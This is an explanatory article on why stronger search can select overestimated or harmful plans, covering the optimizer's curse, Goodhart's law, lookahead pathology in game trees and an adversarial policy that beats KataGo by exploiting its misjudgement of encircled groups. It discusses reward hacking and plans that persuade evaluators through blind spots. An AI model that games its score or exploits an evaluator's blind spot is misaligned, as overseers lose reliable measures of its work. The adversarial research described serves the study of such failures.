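# How search depth and evaluation error affect the risk that AI systems pursue harmful plans

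## How a planner searches, scores and picks a plan

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing what to do by predicting where several courses of action would lead and comparing the results. Chess programs, navigation apps, warehouse robots and the language-model agents that write software all do this. Most of them generate candidate plans, score each one, and pick the plan with the best score. Letting a system look further ahead or compare more candidates usually improves its choices. But the scores are estimates, and while some of their errors matter less as the search grows, others become more likely to determine which plan is chosen, which can lead the system to pick a harmful one.

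A navigation app is a small-scale planner that generates routes, scores each by its expected travel time and recommends the quickest. In December 2017 the Skirball Fire shut the 405 freeway in the Sepulveda Pass in Los Angeles. The TV station KARE 11 explained that Waze moves drivers off gridlocked roads and onto quieter streets, even if those streets are empty because people have fled the fire. LAist's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017) reported a police warning that apps had sent some drivers into burning neighbourhoods. Those routes scored highly because an empty street normally means a quick trip.

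### Depth, width and horizon

A *plan* is a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing actions, that a system proposes or carries out. Its *score* is the value the system assigns to it, using a formula, a learned network or a human judge. Its *true value* is how good the plan is by the standard that the designers or users care about. For a driver, that includes arriving unhurt. *Evaluation error* is the score minus the true value, so a positive error is an overestimate.

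*Search depth* is how many steps ahead a system works out the consequences of an action before scoring the result. A route planner with a depth of one looks at the next junction and takes whichever road points towards the destination. A deeper planner follows that road on the map and sees that it ends at a river. *Search width* is the number of alternatives a system compares before it picks one. *Search strength* is the total effort it spends comparing plans, through depth, width or both.

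Depth and width are hard to separate because the number of possible plans grows with depth. With ten options at every step, a planner has ten possible plans at depth one, a hundred at depth two and a thousand at depth three. *Tree search*, the method behind most strong game programs, branches over moves and replies in this way and uses the scores of later positions to choose the current move. Language models can search similarly. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) studies a procedure that keeps the best few partial answers at each reasoning step and writes several continuations of each. Keeping four and continuing each four ways gives sixteen scored candidates per step. Looking further ahead therefore replaces guesses about the near future with worked-out consequences, but it also multiplies the scored end points from which the search can pick an overestimate.

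The *planning horizon* is how far into the future consequences count in the score, which is distinct from how far ahead the planner searches. Designers often set it with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the weight of a consequence by γ for every step of delay. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum serves as the effective horizon, which is 10 steps when γ = 0.9 and 100 steps when γ = 0.99. A planner may count consequences a hundred steps away but work out only the first three steps, so its score depends on a guess about the other 97.

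### Four ways for a score to be wrong

*Random noise* pushes some scores up and others down with no pattern. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height is only loosely correlated with ability, so the coach ends up with players who are better than average but not the best available. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, treat this as the most basic form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it to control outcomes. They consider it unavoidable because selecting on any inexact measure also selects for its errors.

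*Consistent bias* shifts scores in one direction. If an app underestimates every journey time by a tenth, the routes keep the same ranking, so the driver takes the same route but arrives later than expected. Bias affects the choice when it depends on a feature that some plans have and others lack. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) imagine a reward model (a network that learns to predict which outputs people or a checker would rate highly) that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting hard for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

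With *rare large overestimates*, nearly all scores are about right and a few are far too high. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a wind gauge that reads accurately up to its design limit and too low beyond it. Anyone who learned the link between readings and storm damage in ordinary weather will underestimate the damage from the worst storms. The evacuated streets of Los Angeles are another example. The rule that quiet streets are quick had worked on ordinary days, but a search for the quickest route led to streets where the rule failed.

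*Wrong predictions of what an action will cause* can ruin a plan even if the system judges every outcome correctly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills but forgets that many windmills in one area slow the wind. Something similar happened in Scotland in 2026, when Google Maps wrongly showed the A9 as closed and directed traffic onto a single-track lane with no passing places. The travel time for the empty lane did not predict how long the drive would take once everyone was directed there. Clubic's *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* describes motorhomes, a coach and a driver towing a boat all reversing whenever they met oncoming traffic, and a resident whose ten-minute drive took nearly 45 minutes.

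High accuracy on past data gives little protection against this last kind of error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model of treatment outcomes that is accurate, stable and calibrated on data with randomly assigned treatments, yet the treatment level it ranks highest has a true outcome of zero. If the truly best level is t₀ on a scale from 0 to 1, the model's forecast for its top-ranked level is (1 + t₀)/2 of the best achievable outcome, which is 95 per cent when t₀ = 0.9. Giving everyone the top-ranked treatment changes the mix of treatments from the one in the data, and the model performs much worse on the new mix. Planners that use a world model, a learned predictor of what follows each action, run the same risk at every step.

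### Noise alone: better plans, bigger disappointments

When a planner ranks options by unbiased estimates and picks the top one, that option's true value will, on average, fall short of its estimate. This happens because an option is more likely to rank first if its error is positive. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Their example, which *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, has three options that are all worth exactly zero, with estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is therefore the expected disappointment. For thirty options it is about 2, according to a textbook passage by Russell and Norvig in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

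Search can't improve the outcome in that illustration because the options are equally good. Smith and Winkler also simulated options of unequal value and found that the disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. (Their 2007 correction replaced the simulated figures but did not change that result.) Suppose the plans differ, with each plan's true value drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its evaluation error drawn independently from the same distribution. The score is the sum of the two, with standard deviation √2. If m(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, the winner's expected score is √2 × m(n). Value and error contribute to the sum in the same way, so on average each makes up half of any given score. The values of m(n) are 1.54 for ten draws, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. Max Grossmann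 calculates the last value by numerical integration.

| Plans compared | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

More search improves the result throughout the table, although it also widens the gap between forecast and result. A perfect scorer choosing from a thousand plans would get 3.24, so the noise loses about 30 per cent of the achievable value. Searching a thousand plans with the noisy scorer does about as well as searching 55 with a perfect one. The noise makes search less efficient, but it is no reason to stop searching. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with choosing among treatments after an experiment, makes this point in terms of regret. A decision-maker who picks the best option has no regret, however inflated the estimate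 for that option was.

The split is half and half because the spreads are equal. In general, the real share of a winner's lead is s²/(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the true values and e that of the errors. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this share in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four rewrites, the loop scored them on a small set of test questions, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher. With 16 test questions, 1 to 51 per cent of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate was real. In a separate pre-registered run, the final score overstated accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the loop used 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256.

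Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that combines each estimate with a prior expectation of how good such options usually are, which lowers high scores. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* and its commenters disagree about how much this changes. In the example above, the correction halves every score, which fixes the forecast but leaves the same plan in first place. It can change the choice if some estimates are noisier than others. One commenter gave the example of nine boxes that each hold 45 coins and have very noisy labels, the highest of which is 60, and a tenth box with a reliable label of 50. Choosing the box with the highest label yields five fewer coins than choosing the reliable one, which the correction favors. The correction requires knowing how noisy each label is.

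Noise is harmless only under certain conditions, one of which is that good plans keep turning up as the pool grows. Dalal and colleagues analyse a pool of n candidates in which only one is correct, better than all the others by a margin Δ, and the noise has standard deviation σ. Selection inflates the expected score of the best-scoring wrong candidate by roughly σ√(2 log(n−1)) but does not inflate the correct one's. Once this inflation exceeds Δ, the top wrong candidate has the higher expected score. For Δ = 3σ, their formula predicts that this happens at about 90 candidates. That estimate is too low, because the square-root expression badly overstates the expected maximum unless n is enormous, as DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) show in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*. With exact values, it happens only after 400 candidates.

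Noise can also do harm when a search could have kept what it already had. In Hu and Tang's experiments, only 4 to 39 per cent of the rewrites after the first round improved on the existing instruction. They prove that if all candidates are equally and slightly harmful, and each round uses fresh test questions, a loop that accepts every apparent improvement makes the instruction steadily worse while recording a gain at each step. The decline is faster when each round tests more candidates.

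### One flawed plan in a thousand

A variant of the first example adds a defect, so that one plan in every thousand, on average, scores 6 but has a true value of −10. The chance that a pool of n plans contains at least one of these is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. An ordinary plan scores above 6 only about once in 90,000 draws, so the planner nearly always picks a flawed plan if the pool contains one.

| Plans compared | Chance that the pool contains a flawed plan | Chance that the planner picks one | Expected true value of the pick |
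|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.98 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 62.5% | −5.4 |

The planner does best when it considers 25 to 30 plans, and the plan it picks is then worth about 1.1. The benefit of searching is gone by around 175 plans, and beyond that the designers would do better to pick a plan at random.

The defect barely raises the scorer's average error. Scores miss the true value by an average of 0.80 without it and 0.81 with it. A scorer with twice the ordinary noise but no such defect misses by an average of 1.60, yet a search over a thousand plans with that scorer still returns a plan worth about 1.45, and a larger search would return a better one. An engineer who compared the two scorers by average error would choose the dangerous one. Whether search is safe depends more on the kind of error than on its average size.

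The risk also depends on how high the flawed plan scores. If it scores 3 instead of 6, with its true value still at −10, the planner picks it 0.9 per cent of the time from 10 plans, 1.8 per cent from 100 and practically never from 1,000, because among 1,000 plans some ordinary one almost certainly scores higher. Overestimated plans become more dangerous as the search grows only if they outscore the best ordinary plans.

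Mathematical work on Goodhart's law generalizes this contrast using the tails of the error distribution, which describe how quickly very large errors become rare. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, assume that true value and error are independent. Harder selection then keeps producing better plans if the errors have light tails, like the normal curve. But if the errors have heavy tails, sufficiently heavier than those of the true values, extreme selection picks almost purely for error and the result is no better than a random plan. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, apply this distinction to the reward models that steer language models.

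If a plan's error is independent of its true value, however, the result cannot be worse than random. In the second example it is far worse because the flawed plan has both a large error and a terrible true value. One reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post thought independence implausible because a proposal full of clever manipulation would not mislead an expert reader the way random noise does. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. They construct a case with heavy-tailed errors in which the largest errors go with the lowest true values, so pushing the score up drives the true value to its minimum.

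This can happen even without heavy tails or rare defects. Majka and El-Mhamdi also derive how much true value changes, on average, with each extra point of score when true value and error are both normally distributed: (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the true values, b is the variance of the errors and c is the covariance between them. They show that this is positive whenever true values vary more than errors. But if the errors have twice the standard deviation of the true values and the correlation between the two is −0.75, the formula gives −0.25, so each extra point of score lowers true value by a quarter of a point on average.

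### Bad plans, harmful plans and persuasive plans

A wrong pick does not always do damage. A merely *bad* plan, such as a slow route or a longer answer that is no better, is worth less than its score or less than an alternative the planner passed over, but it leaves nobody worse off than doing nothing would have. A *harmful* plan does leave people worse off. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) make a similar distinction between a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless, and a strong form, in which it is harmful.

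The two numerical examples fall on opposite sides of this line. If doing nothing has a true value of zero, a plan is harmful when its true value is below zero. With noise alone, the chance that the winner is harmful is exactly 1/(n+1), falling from 9 per cent with ten plans to 0.1 per cent with a thousand. With the one-in-a-thousand flaw added, it rises above 60 per cent.

Some harmful plans also *persuade* the evaluator, meaning that something in the plan itself raises its score. A mild example is a project proposal with a beautifully written summary that leaves out the main risk. A cruder method is to tamper with the score directly, like the teacher in Manheim and Garrabrant's example who changes the grades, which does nothing for learning and makes the grades useless as a measure of it. Both are forms of *reward hacking*, gaining a high score in a way that does not serve the purpose the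 score was meant to measure. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the word "adversarial" for cases where an agent with its own goals exploits someone else's measure. Gao and colleagues left such cases out of their 2022 scaling laws because the models they studied were too weak to manipulate an evaluator, and warned that the laws might stop holding once models could.

A system can produce a persuasive plan without intending to persuade anyone. Nobody designed the flawed plan in the second example to score 6; it was in the pool, and a large enough search found it. If one proposal in a thousand happens to fall in a reviewer's blind spot, a system that drafts thousands of proposals and submits the one the reviewer likes most will find it, even if nothing in the system represents the reviewer.

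Persuasive plans need their own category because the usual safeguard, a second estimate, works badly on them. An independent second estimate exposes most lucky overestimates, since the luck is unlikely to repeat. But when a plan has persuaded a judge, a second reading by that judge, or by another with the same blind spot, repeats the error. A judge who sees only the plan's description also has no other evidence that could reveal the error.

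## Constructed games in which looking further ahead worsens play

When a planner scores each plan directly and the errors in its scores are only random noise, comparing more plans usually leads to a better choice. A chess program must also account for its opponent's choices, so it scores positions several moves ahead and combines those scores into one for each move it could make now. In some games, combining the scores makes the errors grow, and the program plays worse the further it looks ahead. Researchers call this *lookahead pathology* and have studied it mostly in artificial games simple enough to solve exactly. It is a failure of competence, since the program has no harmful aim and picks a losing move while trying to win.

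### Minimax on a small tree

*Minimax* is the standard way to combine scores in a two-player game. *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) illustrates it with a program that can make move B or move C, each of which allows the opponent two replies. The positions after B score −5 and 2 for the program, and those after C score 3 and 1. The opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, so B is worth −5 and C is worth 1, and the program plays C. A deeper search works back to the current position in the same way, taking the lowest score wherever the opponent moves and the highest wherever the program moves.

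If the search reached the end of every possible game, it would use real results and choose perfectly. Chess has far too many positions for that, so programs stop at some depth and estimate the value of the positions there. Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009), in *Error Minimizing Minimax*, worked out what one step of minimax does to the errors in those estimates. Suppose every position is either won or lost for the player to move, each player has two moves, and the estimate is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently for each position. There are three cases:

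- If both moves win, the search misjudges the position only when it misjudges both moves, which happens 1 per cent of the time.
- If one move wins and the other loses, the search must misjudge the winning move and judge the losing one correctly, which happens 9 per cent of the time.
- If both moves lose, one mistake is enough to make the position look won, and the error rate rises to 19 per cent.

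Lost positions therefore amplify errors, for the same reason that the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Every game that both players can win contains lost positions. Whether deeper search increases error overall depends on the positions around them. If both moves from a lost position lead to positions where every reply wins for the opponent, two steps of search cut the error from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent.

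Applying these rules repeatedly gives the chance that minimax picks the right move when one of its two moves wins and the other loses. In the middle column below, every won position has exactly one winning move. In the right-hand column, the other move also wins half the time in positions further down the tree.

| Search depth (moves by either side) | Only one winning move | Other move wins half the time |
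|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 5 | 73% | 89% |
| 7 | 64% | 89% |

The estimates are equally accurate at every depth in both columns. In the unforgiving game, a player who looks seven moves ahead instead of one loses most of the advantage over tossing a coin. In the more forgiving game, looking further ahead makes almost no difference.

### The discovery of lookahead pathology

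Don Beal found the effect in 1980 while trying to explain why minimax works. Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, in *Search Versus Knowledge*, recount that he built a simple mathematical model, expecting scores passed back from a search to be more reliable than direct estimates. They were slightly less reliable, a result he called "disappointing". Dana Nau found the effect independently and, in *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980), described an infinite class of game trees in which searching deeper makes decisions increasingly random.

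Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, then demonstrated that deeper search can produce worse moves in a playable game, which Judea Pearl had invented for a different purpose. The game starts with a board of randomly placed ones and zeros. One player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half, the other does the same horizontally, and they alternate until a single square remains. If it holds a 1, the player who moved last wins. To keep the game fair, each square starts as a 1 with probability 0.382. The natural way to score a position is to count its ones, and this count predicts the winner much more accurately towards the end of the game.

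Nau counted only decisions in which one move wins and the other loses. In games of up to seven moves, deeper search tended to raise the chance of choosing correctly. In longer games it lowered that chance increasingly often, unless the search came within a move of the end. Better estimates near the end of the game did not offset the errors that minimax added when passing them back up the tree. According to Abramson (1985), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, Pearl found in 1983 that accuracy must rise by more than 50 per cent with each additional level of the tree to offset these errors.

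### Three factors

In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) simulated several kinds of game and tested real ones to bring together three decades of competing explanations for why looking further ahead can worsen play. They identified three main factors.

*Branching factor* is the number of moves available in each position. More moves give the search more chances to find an overestimate. With ten moves and a 10 per cent error rate, the chance that a lost position looks won after a one-step search is 65 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for two moves.

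*Local similarity* is how close the true values of nearby positions are to each other. When it is high, a won position usually has several winning moves, so misjudging one of them rarely matters. The two columns of the table differ in local similarity.

The third factor is the coarseness of the score, or how few different values it can take. If the score can only be "win" or "loss", a deep search often gives every available move the same value, which leaves the choice to chance. In the doctoral thesis *Patologija v hevrističnih preiskovalnih algoritmih*, Luštrek (2007) explains how this factor interacts with the others. Each minimax step narrows the range of values, so a score that starts with too few values ends up behaving like a win-or-loss score. The range narrows faster when the branching factor is high and more slowly when nearby positions are similar.

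### Monte Carlo tree search

Many newer programs, including the Go program KataGo, use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds its tree unevenly and combines scores by averaging. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, asked whether this method can also get worse with more search. They studied its most common version, UCT, which repeats three steps. It first goes down the tree from the current position, at each point choosing the move with the highest value of

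average score + c × √(ln N / n),

where N is the number of visits to the position and n the number of visits to the move. The second term favours moves that the search has rarely tried, and the exploration constant c sets how strongly. On reaching a new position, UCT estimates its value, or uses the real result if the game is over. It then adds that value to the averages of all the positions it passed through. When the budget runs out, it plays the move with the best average. At the opponent's turns it reverses the scores, so both sides steer towards moves that look good for them.

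The average comes to reflect good play if the search concentrates on the best moves for both sides, but spreading visits evenly brings in many positions that competent players would never reach.

### Critical win-loss games

Nguyen and Ramanujan needed games that were large enough for a long search and whose true values were known, so they invented *critical win-loss games*. Every position is a win for one player or the other. If the player to move is losing, every move leads to another lost position. If the player to move is winning, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each of the others gives the win to the opponent with probability γ, called the *critical rate* (not the discount factor, which researchers write with the same letter). At γ = 0 no move is ever a mistake, and at γ = 1 every winning position has exactly one winning move. A program can generate positions as the search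 reaches them, so the games can be as large as the experimenters like.

Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each combination of settings and ran UCT with budgets of 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 iterations. Each iteration adds one position to the tree. The main games were 50 moves long. To imitate the errors of a real program, they drew each position's score from the distribution of scores that the chess engine Stockfish gives to won or lost positions. They also varied the branching factor and the exploration constant. For each budget, they divided the share of games in which UCT found a winning first move by the share at a budget of 10. A ratio below 1 means more search made the decision worse.

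The critical rate, γ, had the largest effect. At γ = 1, a larger budget made the search worse regardless of the branching factor, exploration constant or source of scores. At γ = 0.9, this effect was clearest when many moves were available and the search explored them more evenly, and at γ = 0.5 it almost disappeared. The result for γ = 1 also held in games of 200 and 2,000 moves and with scores taken from an Othello program.

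Ordinary minimax also got worse with deeper search in these games, particularly when γ was 0.7 or higher. UCT often chose well in them with a small budget and badly with a larger one, whereas many methods fail at a given game on any budget. In Pearl's board-splitting game, UCT showed little or no sign of getting worse with more search, but those trials had to be small because the program must store the whole tree to know the true values.

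### How averaging hides the better move

Looking further ahead can worsen play even when the program scores every position perfectly. With perfect scores, a program that looked only one move ahead would always choose correctly, so any mistake must come from how UCT combines the scores.

If b is the number of moves available in each position, then on average a fraction

k = 1 − γ(1 − 1/b)

of the moves from a winning position keep the win. Consider a winning move and a losing move from the same position. Immediately after them, 100 per cent of positions are won for the program in the first case and none in the second. Each further *ply*, or move by one player, multiplies the difference between the two percentages by k, so after m plies the difference is k^m. With two moves per position and γ = 1, k is ½ and the gap halves every time.

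| Plies after the move | Positions won, after the winning move | Positions won, after the losing move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.3% | 6.3 points |
| 10 | 33.4% | 33.3% | 0.1 points |

The two parts of the tree are almost indistinguishable ten plies down. At γ = 0.5, they still differ by 5.6 points at that depth.

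The same reasoning gives the share of winning positions in the whole tree. If f(2d) is that share 2d plies below a position that the program is winning with its own move to come, then f(0) = 1 and

f(2d + 2) = k² × f(2d) + (1 − k).

For k = ½ this gives 100 per cent, 75 per cent and 68.8 per cent at the first three even levels, and the share approaches 1/(1 + k), or two-thirds. (The closed formula printed in the paper gives 2 − k instead of 1 at the starting position, but the recurrence is correct.)

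Each new level doubles the number of positions and halves the difference in percentages, so the winning move's lead grows by exactly one won position per level. Suppose a search spreads its visits evenly and tries the two moves from each position in random order. After about 100 positions, the winning move leads by five or six won positions. Because the search has reached only some of the positions in the bottom level, chance shifts that lead by about two (one standard deviation). After about 98,000 positions, the lead is 15 or 16, but chance shifts it by about 74. The search picks the winning move almost every time after 100 positions and about 58 per cent of the time after 98,000.

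Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that at γ = 1, UCT with perfect scores gets worse if the exploration constant is at least √(N³ / (2 ln N)), where N is the number of positions searched. A constant that large forces UCT to explore evenly. This minimum is about 330 for a search of 100 positions and 6.6 million for 100,000, whereas the standard formula from which UCT derives uses √2, or about 1.4. The theorem therefore has little bearing on programs with ordinary settings. The experiments are stronger evidence, because the search often got worse with far smaller constants than the theorem requires. With perfect scores, though, the effect appeared only when exploration was high.

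Exploring more is a common remedy when UCT overlooks good moves, but in these games it can worsen play. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting decision quality against the search budget before relying on UCT in a new application.

### Why chess mostly escapes

Chess programs have generally played better the deeper they searched, and Zuckerman and colleagues say the same of popular games in general. The reason is not obvious. Early explanations were based on the similarity between nearby positions, and Nau found that making nearby positions strongly similar in the board-splitting game could stop deeper search from worsening play. Pearl doubted that nearby chess positions are similar enough to have this effect, because one bad move can ruin almost any good position.

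Nguyen and Ramanujan made measurements that seem to support him. They used deep Stockfish searches to estimate the critical rate of chess positions, with about 20,000 positions in each of four samples. About 40 to 50 per cent of the positions had a rate above 0.9, the range in which UCT did worst in the constructed games. This probably overstates the critical rate in chess, because they counted any position with a positive score as won and any with a negative score as lost. A move from slightly better to slightly worse therefore counts as turning a win into a loss, even if the game would have ended in a draw either way.

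Pearl's explanation was that real games often end early. A checkmate ten moves ahead needs no estimate, because the rules settle the result, and positions just before it are also easier to judge. A deeper search finds more of these certain results, which can offset the errors that minimax adds. Board splitting has no early endings because every game lasts the same number of moves.

Abramson tested this idea by changing only the score. The new version still counted ones but also detected some positions that were already decided, such as a board with a complete row of ones. Over 100 random games per setting, deeper search worsened play on some boards with the original score but not with the new one. In a game of 12 moves where deeper search helped with either score, a player who looked ahead to level 10 won 66 games with the original score and 90 with the new one. Abramson (1985), in *An Explanation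 of and Cure for Minimax Pathology*, also proved that a player using a score that ignores certain forced wins becomes less likely to move towards them as the search deepens. This is good evidence that recognising early wins can cure the problem, though only in board splitting.

Sadikov and colleagues studied a real chess ending, king and rook against king, for which a database gives the exact number of moves to checkmate from every position. They added random noise to those numbers and searched up to 32 plies ahead. In this ending, neighbouring positions are similar and there are many ways to blunder, yet deeper search did little to improve the accuracy of the scores and often reduced it. Play still improved with depth and then levelled off, as long as the noise was no more than about three moves. Minimax made nearly all positions look closer to checkmate than they were, but the shift was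 similar everywhere, so it barely affected which move ranked first.

Another explanation is that the constructed games treat errors unrealistically. *Why Minimax Works* (Lustrek, Gams and Bratko, 2005) argues that errors become less likely in deeper searches, and that this alone can remove the pathology. The constructed games also usually give each position its own independent error, whereas Wilson and colleagues point out that a program which misjudges one position will probably misjudge the positions that follow from it. Shared errors leave fewer chances for a single overestimate to decide the search, but they also make evaluating the later positions less informative.

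The Chessprogramming wiki describes a 1994 experiment by Don Beal and Martin Smith in which deeper search improved chess play even though the positions at the end of the search had random scores. The highest of many random numbers tends to be larger than the highest of a few, so such a search favours positions that give the program more moves to choose from, which is often an advantage in chess.

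Looking further ahead sometimes worsens play in real games too. According to Zuckerman and colleagues, the 2010 study by Nau and colleagues found that it led to worse decisions in 5.5 to 9.2 per cent of positions in two chess endings, even though it helped overall. In a modified version of kalah, an African board game, the problem occurred throughout the game when players had enough moves to choose from.

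Wilson and colleagues tried to deal with such positions by tracking the estimated error along with each score and discarding the results of a deeper search when they were less reliable than a direct estimate. In 10,000 board-splitting games, this stopped play from getting worse with depth. But the method requires knowing how often the scores are wrong, and it cannot use the usual shortcuts for skipping irrelevant moves, so in a game like chess it would search less deeply in the same time.

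The problem can also arise without an opponent. Nau and colleagues also tested the 8-puzzle, in which one player slides numbered tiles into order, and deeper search led to worse decisions in 19.7 per cent of positions. Zuckerman and colleagues cite a route-finding study in which more than 90 per cent of the problems showed some degree of pathology. *Thinking Too Much*, which examines route-finding in detail, treats pathology as a practical problem there but a largely theoretical one in two-player games.

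## KataGo: more search reduces a flaw in evaluation but does not remove it

KataGo is an open-source Go program, released by David Wu in 2019, that many professional players use to analyse games. In ordinary play it shows none of the lookahead pathology of the constructed games, and its rating climbs steadily as it searches more. But it misjudges one kind of position so badly that a human who knows how to exploit the error can beat it. Researchers reran some of these positions with up to a billion steps of search, which makes KataGo an unusually direct test of how far search can correct an error in evaluation.

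### How KataGo picks a move

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and has two main output branches. The *policy network* gives each legal move a probability, a quick guess at how much a search would favour it. The *value network* estimates the chance of winning. KataGo learned both by playing against itself, training the policy network to imitate the results of its searches and the value network to predict the winner.

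Monte Carlo tree search then combines the two. It works much like UCT in the constructed games, except that the policy network steers it towards promising moves. At each point in the tree it follows the move with the highest value of

average score + α × p × √N / (1 + n),

where p is the policy network's probability for the move, N and n again count the visits to the position and to the move, and the constant α sets how widely the search explores. The value network scores each new position. One pass down the tree, which adds one position, is a *visit*. When the visits for a turn run out, KataGo plays one of the moves it has visited most.

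*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the strongest KataGo of 2022 was about as good as a weak professional when it played straight from its policy network, with no search. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) estimates that networks from December 2023 and May 2024 become superhuman at about 64 visits per move.

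### A ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group. If the opponent fills every empty point next to a group, they capture it and remove it from the board. A group that can no longer escape capture counts as dead even while its stones are still in place, so players often leave it alone and play elsewhere. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

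To set the trap, the attacker places a small group that looks dead as bait, and KataGo builds a ring of connected stones around it. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. The ring is now caught between the bait and the attacker's outer stones, and the attacker captures all of it when it has no empty neighbouring points left. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the bait in time, but it scores the ring as safe and plays elsewhere.

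In a typical game described by Wang and colleagues, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 per cent before move 10. The attacker laid the bait from move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. In most such games, KataGo's estimate stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and then collapses, often just one move before the capture.

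The ring shape seems to cause the error. Tseng and colleagues built a position on an 11-by-11 board in which Black is winning and tested a Go program on it that they had trained in much the same way as KataGo. At 512 visits, the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9 per cent. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7 per cent. More search also corrected the mistake in the original position, where the estimate fell to 6.5 per cent at 2,048 visits.

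According to Wu, the network learned to judge whether a group is safe from local patterns, which fail on large groups that loop back on themselves. Such groups are normally very rare, so self-play gave the network few chances to correct this error.

### Training an opponent to find the flaw

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the *adversary*, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. They gave the adversary no information about rings. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. Its own network was much smaller and started from random settings. When the adversary searched ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by sampling from KataGo's policy network. The researchers raised the difficulty in 28 stages, from an early KataGo without search to the strongest version at 131,072 visits.

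The researchers' first adversary won differently, by luring KataGo into passing and ending the game while KataGo was behind on points. They blocked this with a rule against early passing and trained again, and the new adversary found the ring. Training it took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, just under 14 per cent of the computing they estimate was used to train KataGo. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) reports that 8 per cent of KataGo's training compute was already enough to win 94 games out of 100 against a superhuman version.

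| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The ban on early passing applied in the first two rows. Without it, the adversary won 97.3 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between 82 and 72 per cent could be chance, but the decline from 100 per cent is clear.

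KataGo fell into the trap more often than these win rates show. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, examined 50 games against KataGo at a million visits. The adversary lost nine, but in five of those it had reached a winning position and then let the ring escape. KataGo had therefore been losing at some point in 46 of the 50 games.

The adversary is otherwise a poor Go player. It ranked at about novice level on a public server, and a team member who was new to Go beat it. It beats KataGo by exploiting one specific weakness in KataGo's play, which people can exploit too. After studying the adversary's games, Pelrine beat KataGo at 100,000 visits without computer help. He also beat a leading KataGo-based program on the server after giving it a head start of nine stones. With that head start, a human professional would win almost every game against any opponent.

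### Up to a billion visits in lost positions

The adversary's win rate could fall as KataGo searches more even if search doesn't improve KataGo's judgement of rings. The adversary assumes that KataGo plays without searching, so its predictions of KataGo's moves get worse as KataGo searches more. KataGo might also build fewer rings when it searches more. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo, searching with 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary. Pelrine found the last position in each game from which KataGo could still have won, and the team ran the search again from there with more visits.

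More search improves KataGo's judgement. It ranked a winning move first in two of the ten positions at 5,000 visits, in five at 50,000, in seven at 250,000 and in eight at 500,000. In six further positions, where the capture was only three moves away, KataGo solved five at 500,000 visits and the sixth at 2.5 million.

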